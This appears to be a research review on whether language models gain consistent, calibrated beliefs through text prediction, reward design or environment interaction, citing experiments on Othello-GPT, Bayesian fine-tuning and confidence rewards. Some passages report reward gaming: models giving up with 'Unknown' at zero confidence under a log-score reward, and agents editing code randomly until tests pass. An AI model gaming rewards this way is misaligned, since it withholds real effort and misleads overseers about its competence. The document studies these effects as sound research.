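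A model has too few weights to memorise everything it reads. It could store thousands of forum threads about one function separately, but it would take less capacity to store what the function does and use that for every thread, including new ones. This can work even if the text contains some contradictions. If most writers have tested the function and a few are mistaken, a model can predict both groups by representing what the function does and who tends to get it wrong. But this argument doesn't guarantee that the model's own answers will resemble those of the better-informed group.

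The text view is narrower than the view that language is enough for intelligence in general. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes current investment in AI as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale, and argues that intelligence involves far more than language. But a model could lack much of the rest and still have consistent, well-calibrated beliefs.

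### Prediction and Bayes' rule

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a phrase continues with "rises" 70% of the time. A model that gives "rises" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61, while an overconfident model that gives it 0.9 averages 0.76.

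The same score favours updating on evidence. Imagine that half of the documents in a collection record flips of a fair coin, and half record flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but none of them mention which coin it was. After three heads in a row, the probability of the biased coin is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

and the probability of a fourth head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84. A model has to give this answer to predict the documents as well as possible, whatever calculation it uses to get there. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* puts the point more generally: a Bayesian predictor is the one that adapts fastest, on average, to whichever task it is facing.

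Real models do something like this with coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues put sequences of flips in the prompt and found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule. The models' errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin. Their updates were more accurate than the undersized ones Imran and colleagues measured, perhaps because coin flips are simpler evidence than sentences about favourite authors.

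There are exceptions, though. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, even where order should make no difference. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* describes a problem that comes from text prediction itself. In the cipher rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, every message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded words are. But a model that reads the cipher imperfectly will lean towards more probable text. In the same way, a model could favour a familiar falsehood over an unfamiliar truth.

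### A board inside a list of moves

The classic experiment for the text view used a small model and the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves doesn't state.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as the names of squares. The model started from random weights and never saw a board or a rule. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without the games that started with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error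 rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network's activations. This shows that the model's activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it.

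To find out, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. They then let the model finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing legal moves called out and then finding seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game.

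*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a simpler, linear probe works if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer could flip a disc in the model's representation of the board.

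Nanda and colleagues also found that the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct full board. They suggest that it has a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use both methods. A model can evidently learn an accurate picture of the world from text and still reach some of its answers another way, so those answers could conflict with that picture.

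*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that probing with 64 separate classifiers, one per square, can't measure how well the squares fit together as a board. Using a different method, it retests the hypothesis on seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and reports more direct evidence for it.

Othello-GPT learned to track the board without ever choosing a move, so a model can learn to track a persistent environment from records alone. But an Othello record is unusually complete, because the moves determine the board exactly. A programmer's forum post, by contrast, leaves out most of what was on the screen.

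### Learning to experiment by watching

Proponents of the interaction view also stress the choice of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn just by watching how to choose them. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with hidden causal links that change every episode. An expert program spends five steps setting each variable in turn and observing the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and picks the best action based on its experiments. The network learned to imitate records of this expert and took no actions during training.

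D never affected E in any of those records, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in episodes where D was the main influence on E. It carried out the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. The optimal strategy matched its choices better than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen the expert test.

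This doesn't contradict the two-box example, because here the expert has no hidden knowledge. Everything it learns about an episode comes from experiments in the record.

In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these properties determined the reward. The agent could change an object to make it unique in shape, for example, then pick it up to test whether shape determined the reward. Agents learned to experiment this way much more readily when they also had to predict written explanations, such as a statement that shape was what counted. In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in all three properties, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape.

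Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which the right property was always one of the same two, then an episode in which the right property was the third. Chinchilla could handle the new property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

The results therefore depend on records of experiments, the chance to run new ones at test time and, in the harder tasks, explanations. Text has plenty of records and explanations. But the network learned a procedure for finding things out within one episode, and its discoveries don't change its weights. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models trained by acting to develop more robust strategies.

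### Calibration as a by-product of prediction

Text prediction may also make a model's answers well calibrated, though this isn't obvious, because training scores individual tokens and the same answer can be phrased in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore grouped answers by meaning. They sampled 50 replies to each question and, where the wording varied, had another model sort them, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the model's confidence.

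To see why prediction would lead to calibration, suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. There is an easy way to improve it. Whenever the largest group has 70% of the probability, make every reply in that group less likely by the same factor, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a question x and a reply z,

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × e^τ if z is in the largest group, and p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

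where τ depends only on the model's confidence. In this case τ = −0.44 brings the group down to 60%, and the average loss per question changes by

0.6 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3 / 0.4) ≈ −0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. Pretraining reduces the loss wherever it easily can, so no such correction should reduce a well-trained model's loss further.

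A model writes one token at a time, so to make all the replies that mean "Paris" less likely, it must start by adjusting the first token, before there is any reply to classify. This requires it to estimate in advance how likely it is to answer "Paris". The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can anticipate its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. Both this step and the assumption that training finds every easy improvement have only partial proofs.

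Nakkiran and colleagues tested three predictions in more than 650 experiments on maths problems and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They expected base models, which have had only pretraining, to be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all of them were, and the small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

They also expected that reinforcement learning could break calibration, because it replaces the log loss with a reward. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Such models go through several kinds of training, so the most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to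 rejected ones. This shows that changing the training objective can harm calibration, but the method uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what learning from an environment would do.

Finally, step-by-step reasoning should make models miscalibrated, since reasoning is meant to reach an answer the model couldn't have anticipated. On maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of their replies. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

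Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation by training a small add-on for Qwen 2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Calibration was better for the combinations of model and answer style where this distribution was easier to predict.

This is good evidence that calibration doesn't require acting. It is weaker evidence for consistency, because a model that expresses uncertainty through its samples has to contradict itself. If it is 60% confident in an answer, it gives a different one 40% of the time. Calibration on ordinary questions also doesn't protect a model from errors that many writers share. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory allows for miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which is built around such errors. They didn't test the confidence models state in words.

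### Imitating a Bayesian

Ordinary text rarely shows anyone changing their mind by exactly the right amount. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, created text that does. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals the right choice. The assistant has to infer the user's fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. Because there are only 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round of feedback and 81% after five.

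Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% after both one round and five. Random guessing would score 33%. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on transcripts of an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and it reached 61%. When they instead used transcripts of the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, the model reached 76%. Human participants, tested on 48 of the users, reached 47%.

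The Bayesian program's guesses, including its mistakes, teach better than correct answers because they follow entirely from what the transcript shows. An assistant that always gets the first flight right is acting on preferences the transcript hasn't revealed, much like the demonstrator in the two-box game. A model could in principle learn to update from correct answers too, since the Bayesian prediction is the best one available, but it would probably need more examples to average out the luck in them.

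The skill carried over to tasks Gemma had not been trained on. Its score after five rounds rose from 37% to 66% on choosing hotels and from 54% to 73% on choosing real products in an online shop.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models' activations in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. Probes could read the user's likely preferences from both fine-tuned versions of Gemma, though more accurately from the one taught by the Bayesian program. The models differed more in whether they used this information. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted activations representing a preference, such as for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as it should. The model taught by the Bayesian program responded correctly 77% of the time, while the one taught by correct answers did so 52% of the time,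 close to the 50% expected by chance.

They also calculated recommendations directly from the beliefs the probes read. For the model taught by the Bayesian program, these matched the program's choices 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own recommendations did (84%). For the other model, the figures were 78% and 69%, so it had useful beliefs that it wasn't fully acting on.

The two versions had the same starting model, task and fine-tuning procedure, so the difference must come from what they imitated. The comparison is as well controlled as any in the debate, and it shows that imitation alone can bring a model's choices closer to its beliefs. But it gives the text view only limited support, because the text came from a program already written to update correctly, and nobody can write such a program for most of the things people argue about.

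### Two routes to the same corner

The best evidence against the text view comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that the usual tests are too easy. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board. It makes illegal moves only in longer sequences, once some columns are full.

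Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations in two ways. One test compares two routes to the same state, such as two ways of driving to the same corner on the way to the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both routes. They sample 30 continuations following one route, and the model fails if it gives any step in any of them a probability below 1% after the other route. The score is the share of cases the model passes.

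The other test compares two different states using the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's predicted differences that are real.

They trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as turns such as "north" and "east". One dataset used the shortest routes, another used shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third used random walks. All three models chose legal turns almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on tournament games and the other on random games. As a practical check, they interfered with the models' routes and games by replacing some of their moves with other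 legal ones:

| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states: precision | Different states: recall | Legal to the end with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
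| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

When no turns were replaced, at least 96% of the Manhattan routes were valid. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, even that map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

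General-purpose language models had similar problems with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It treated such sets alike in only 21% of tests, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so in 53%. This is a failure of logical consistency, although these are older models, and the test can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning.

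### Experts, random moves and acting

The same-state test is strict, since a single rejected step in 30 continuations counts as complete failure. It also favours the models trained on random data. Vafa and colleagues generated the test routes and Othello positions largely by moving at random, so the tests were unfamiliar to the models trained on efficient routes or tournament play. Earlier moves can also help predict what a person will do next. Two tournament openings may lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength, so a good predictor should expect different moves.

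These objections don't account for the results with replaced moves. The models trained on experts went on to make moves that were illegal at any skill level. Experts rarely end up in strange positions, so their records contain little about what to do from one.

The random datasets were also larger. Othello-GPT learned from 20 million random games but only about 110,000 tournament games. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Manhattan model trained on routes in traffic did no better on the same-state test than the one trained on plain shortest routes, despite having about ten times as many journeys and many more parameters. The random walks probably helped more by covering a wider variety of situations, including ones that efficient drivers never get into.

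None of these models acted during training, so the results can't show that acting is necessary. The Othello model with an almost perfect score learned entirely from a record, as did the agent that Richens and colleagues trained on random actions. The results do show that a model trained on a record of competent behaviour can predict that behaviour almost perfectly and still have a patchy account of the world.

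Defenders of the interaction view can still claim an advantage here, because a model that acts will make its own mistakes and see where they lead, which gives it data about the unusual situations it is likely to get into. Random actions provided such data in Othello and Manhattan, but they wouldn't everywhere. Random typing in a terminal, for instance, almost never produces a working program. A defender of the text view could answer that people have already made most of the mistakes worth learning from and have written about many of them. Whether they have written about enough of them probably depends on the subject.

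*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test that goes beyond measuring how well a model predicts its usual data. Researchers repeatedly adapt the model to small artificial datasets that fit a known set of laws, then see how it extends them to new cases. If a model's predictions of planetary orbits rest on Newtonian mechanics, it should easily learn functions that follow Newtonian mechanics. Researchers could use the same test to compare a model that learned from text with one that learned by acting.

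The fairest comparison would train one model by letting it act in an environment, and a second on the full record of the first one's commands and results. Both would train on the same successes and mistakes, but only the first would have chosen the actions. If the text view is right, their beliefs should be equally consistent. Adding more beginners' errors and corrections to a model's training text should also provide much of the benefit of training in an environment.

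## The view that the reward matters more than the interaction

Suppose two models act in the same environment and see the same results. Training rewards one only for completing its task, and rewards the other for also stating accurately how likely it was to succeed. On the reward view, the two models will treat different things as true, or at least report their confidence differently, because the reward determines which information from the environment each model learns to use.

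The reward view can also explain why base models are well calibrated. Pretraining scores them with the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so their calibration would come from the score and not from anything special about text. The Mistral 7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this explanation, since calibration got worse when the training objective changed.

### What an outcome reward encourages

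An outcome reward gives a lucky guess and a justified answer the same score. If one coding agent fixes a bug by finding its cause and another changes lines at random until the tests pass, both get a 1. A false belief reduces the reward only if it makes the model fail. A model that is wrong about which folder a file is in will fail at tasks that need the file, so training should correct that belief. But the reward gives the model no incentive to correct false beliefs that don't affect the result.

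Outcome rewards also favour guessing over admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" has none, so a model graded only on correct answers should always guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy under such grading whatever the model believes about the answer.

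Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers judge their models largely by tests that discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which runs unit tests on the model's code, so checking answers against a working program doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove it either, because the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

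One proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

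A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model's answers can depend on how they are marked. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer. When the questions explained how they would be marked, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. Some of a model's wrong answers may therefore be guesses that it would not give under different rules, and such guesses are poor evidence of what it treats as true.

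An outcome reward can make a model more consistent but less calibrated. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is measured by repeated sampling. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers A gets 0.6. Training on the outcome therefore favours the second model, which never contradicts itself and appears 100% confident in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

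### Adding a score for confidence

Confidence stated in words is a different matter, because under an outcome reward it has no effect on the score at all. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it says it is 10% or 100% sure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues changed this by subtracting a penalty based on the stated confidence:

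reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so on average it is lowest when q equals the true chance of being right. For the model with a 0.6 chance, the average rewards are now

- stating 0.6: 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36
- stating 1.0: 0.6 − (0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1²) = 0.20

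Such a reward might seem to invite cheating. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and avoid the penalty entirely. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If p is the chance of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states q = p, which leaves p². Since p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, compared with 0.36 for an honest attempt with a 0.6 chance of being right.

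Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 0.6 chance earns an average of

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. The proof requires that the penalty for an honestly uncertain answer never outweighs the reward for being correct. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

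Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions with some of the relevant information removed. The model got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right when trained with a reward for correctness alone, but only 20% and 2% when the logarithmic score was added to that reward. By their calculation, giving up under the combined reward gives a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Giving the logarithmic score a smaller weight prevented the problem. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score with nothing for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

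### Calibration without an environment

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but left out one of the two needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with its answer and stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy of the base model with a reward for correctness alone. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems.

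| Training and test | Base model ECE | Correctness reward ECE | Correctness and Brier reward ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness got 63.0% right and the one trained with the added score got 62.1%, both far above the base model's 39.7%.

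Training with the correctness reward seems to have lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, but probably only because the model got more answers right. Its accuracy of 63% and ECE of 0.37 add up to 1, as they would if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, where training hardly changed accuracy, ECE got worse.

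One possible objection is that only the model trained with the added score practised stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty as the other model did, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the other model from doing so, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore mattered much more than the discussion. Tan and colleagues had all their models state a confidence during training, and the correctness-only reward still tended to produce the most overconfidence.

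The correctness-trained model's own output also contained the information needed for better calibration. A second model, trained with an answer key to judge that model's reasoning and answers, reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets.

The added score also reduced contradictions. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence given to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. A model that is 90% sure of Paris in one sample and 80% sure of Lyon in another has a total of 1.7. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the added score had totals close to 1. On unfamiliar datasets, it could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers, and its totals were often above 1, though less so than the correctness-trained model's.

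The reward never compares one answer with another, so this improvement must be a side effect of better calibration. If each stated confidence matches the true chance of being right, the confidences in rival answers can't add up to more than 1.

In all of this training, the model received a question and some paragraphs, wrote one response and got a score. It had no environment to explore, so it couldn't look anything up or test a hypothesis. These results are good evidence that changing the reward can improve calibration, and one kind of consistency, without interaction, but they don't show what interaction would have added.

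### When the right reward isn't enough

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several answers at once. Its version of Qwen3-8B gives three different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the ECE of the model's first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 when training rewarded only correct answers. On programming problems it was 0.37 instead of 0.54, which is better but still poor.

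The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The ECE of the first answer was 0.31, while a model trained to give just one answer and a confidence reached 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, but all three were wrong on more than 70% of the questions. The confidences were consistent with one another but far too high. Lower confidences would have earned more reward, but the model didn't try them often enough during training to learn this.

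A similar problem may explain a failed attempt described in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Instruct on trivia questions with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, although its accuracy was only about 0.7 to 0.8. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, and a model that nearly always says it is about 92% sure rarely produces other confidence levels to strengthen. The researchers had tuned the training only lightly, though, so better settings might have worked. Fine-tuning the same model on examples of suitable confidence brought its ECE down to 0.031.

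### Where the outcomes come from

Defenders of the interaction view can accept all these results and point out that scoring requires a known outcome. HotpotQA and the maths problems came with answer keys. There is no answer key for whether a particular change to a large program will break something else, but an environment can provide the answer by running the changed program.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When the correct answer is known, training can score the model's probabilities directly, and reinforcement learning adds only random noise. Reinforcement learning is the right tool when the model sees only the result of the action it took. For example, sending a message to one department shows whether that department could handle it, but not which of the others could have.

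Environments can also supply many outcomes, which matters because a single outcome can be misleading. If an event with a 60% chance happens, a forecaster who said 100% gets a better Brier score than one who said 60%. The forecaster who said 60% does better only on average over many such events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. In some artificial tasks, researchers can remove the effect of luck by calculating the exact posterior and rewarding the model for matching it, but this is rarely possible elsewhere.

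*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on real-world outcomes. Every day it generates about 2,000 questions that will be settled the next day, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas will be, and keeps about 500. A model searches the web and gives a probability. A day later the system looks up what happened, scores the forecast and updates the model's weights. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds of training.

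This shows that real outcomes can improve calibration, but it doesn't show that the model had to gather its own evidence. Han and colleagues describe earlier work by Turtel and colleagues, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It received its evidence in advance and never searched, yet its accuracy improved substantially with a Brier reward. Neither model could affect the events it was forecasting, so neither could experiment on them.

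Defenders of the interaction view can also reply that a persistent environment can penalize overconfidence without scoring confidence directly. Kalai and colleagues note that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, where confident mistakes have consequences. Suppose an agent is about to delete a file, and the task will fail if the file turns out to be needed. Success earns 1, and checking first reduces the reward by 0.1 but always prevents the mistake. An agent that is 60% sure the file is unnecessary can expect 0.6 if it deletes the file immediately and 0.9 if it checks. At 95% sure, it does better by deleting immediately, with 0.95 against 0.9. The agent therefore does best if its confidence is accurate enough to put it on the right side of 90%. But it doesn't need to be more accurate than that, and its reward doesn't depend on whether it states its confidence accurately when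 asked.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The clearest test would keep the environment the same and change only the reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes close. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recordings of its own attempts to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each step, the model chose an action and stated how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara measured how often the model gave higher confidence to steps from successful attempts than to steps from failed ones. Chance would give 0.5, and the model scored 0.50 before this training. Rewarding it only for matching the recorded actions raised the score to 0.56. Also rewarding its stated confidence, using any of six scoring methods, raised it to between 0.82 and 0.88.

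The gap is probably exaggerated, because the model trained without a score for confidence stated its confidence in a readable form only 56% of the time, and missing values were counted as 50%. A second experiment avoids this problem by rewarding the control version for stating its confidence in the right format, as well as for success. In this experiment, Hathidara trained the model as it played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the control improved on the same measure by 0.02, which could be chance, while four versions with an added score for the accuracy of their confidence improved by 0.05 to 0.10.

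Each version had only one training run, and the smallest of the four improvements was marginal. The model mostly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Still, all the versions acted in the same game and received a reward for success, so the interaction alone didn't produce the improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needed to act for itself, since a recording of the same attempts would have contained the same successes and failures.

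A fuller test would compare models that act with models trained on the full record of the first group's attempts. It would run the comparison twice, once with a reward for success alone and once with an added proper score for confidence. If the reward view is right, the added score should make a large difference and acting should make little. If the interaction view is right, the models that act should have more consistent beliefs even when only success is rewarded. Both could matter, and a control with random rewards would show how much of any change comes from the training process itself.

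The test would also have to measure beliefs that neither reward scores directly, because scoring stated confidence will tend to improve stated confidence. It would be more informative to check whether the models give the same answer when a question is reworded, keep their probabilities consistent across related questions, and bet in line with what they say.

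## Does training on consequences make predictions about the environment more accurate?

A model's prediction about what an action will do is a belief that can be tested by taking the action. Suppose a model playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, predicts that it can put a mug in a microwave whose door is closed. It tries, and the game outputs "Nothing happens." The model was wrong either about whether the door was open or about how doors work in this game.

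In next-observation training, the model receives the history of an episode and the next action, and predicts what the environment will return. Training then corrects the model by comparing its prediction with what the environment did return. Some researchers use the loss from text pretraining for this, while others let the model write out its prediction and reward it for coming close enough. Both methods give feedback on the predicted consequence, whether or not that consequence affects the model's success at the task.

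This is the most direct test of whether consequences can correct beliefs, but the model doesn't have to act, because the actions can come from a record of someone else's play. In that case, the training is ordinary text prediction on unusually informative text.

### Learning an environment from transcripts

Transcripts alone can take a model a long way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had GPT-4o play tens of thousands of episodes in each of four text environments, and kept its failures as well as its successes. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the environment's replies. For a fifth environment, StableToolBench, which imitates the output of software tools, they used 160,000 existing examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the true reply exactly:

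| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

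The table exaggerates how much Qwen2.5-7B learned about what actions do. Predictions must match the environment's replies exactly, so a model also scores higher if it knows how those replies are worded. GPT-5's score on ALFWorld rose from 35% to 67% after it saw three examples, which are probably too few to teach it much more than the wording. The table also compares the trained Qwen2.5-7B with a larger untrained model, so it doesn't show how well Qwen2.5-7B predicted before training.

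A more demanding test is whether the predictions stay consistent over a whole episode. If a model predicts that a drawer opens at step three, it shouldn't describe the drawer as closed at step eight. Li and colleagues let agents act inside the world that the fine-tuned model predicted, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o succeeded in 57.4% of replays and 58.0% of real episodes, a ratio of 0.99.

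Averaged over seven agents, Qwen's ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The model couldn't predict the shop's search results, and its later predictions built on products it had made up. When GPT-4o's shopping episodes began with real search results, its ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio misses contradictions that don't affect whether the actions work, but these results show that a model can keep track of a persistent environment for many steps after learning from records.

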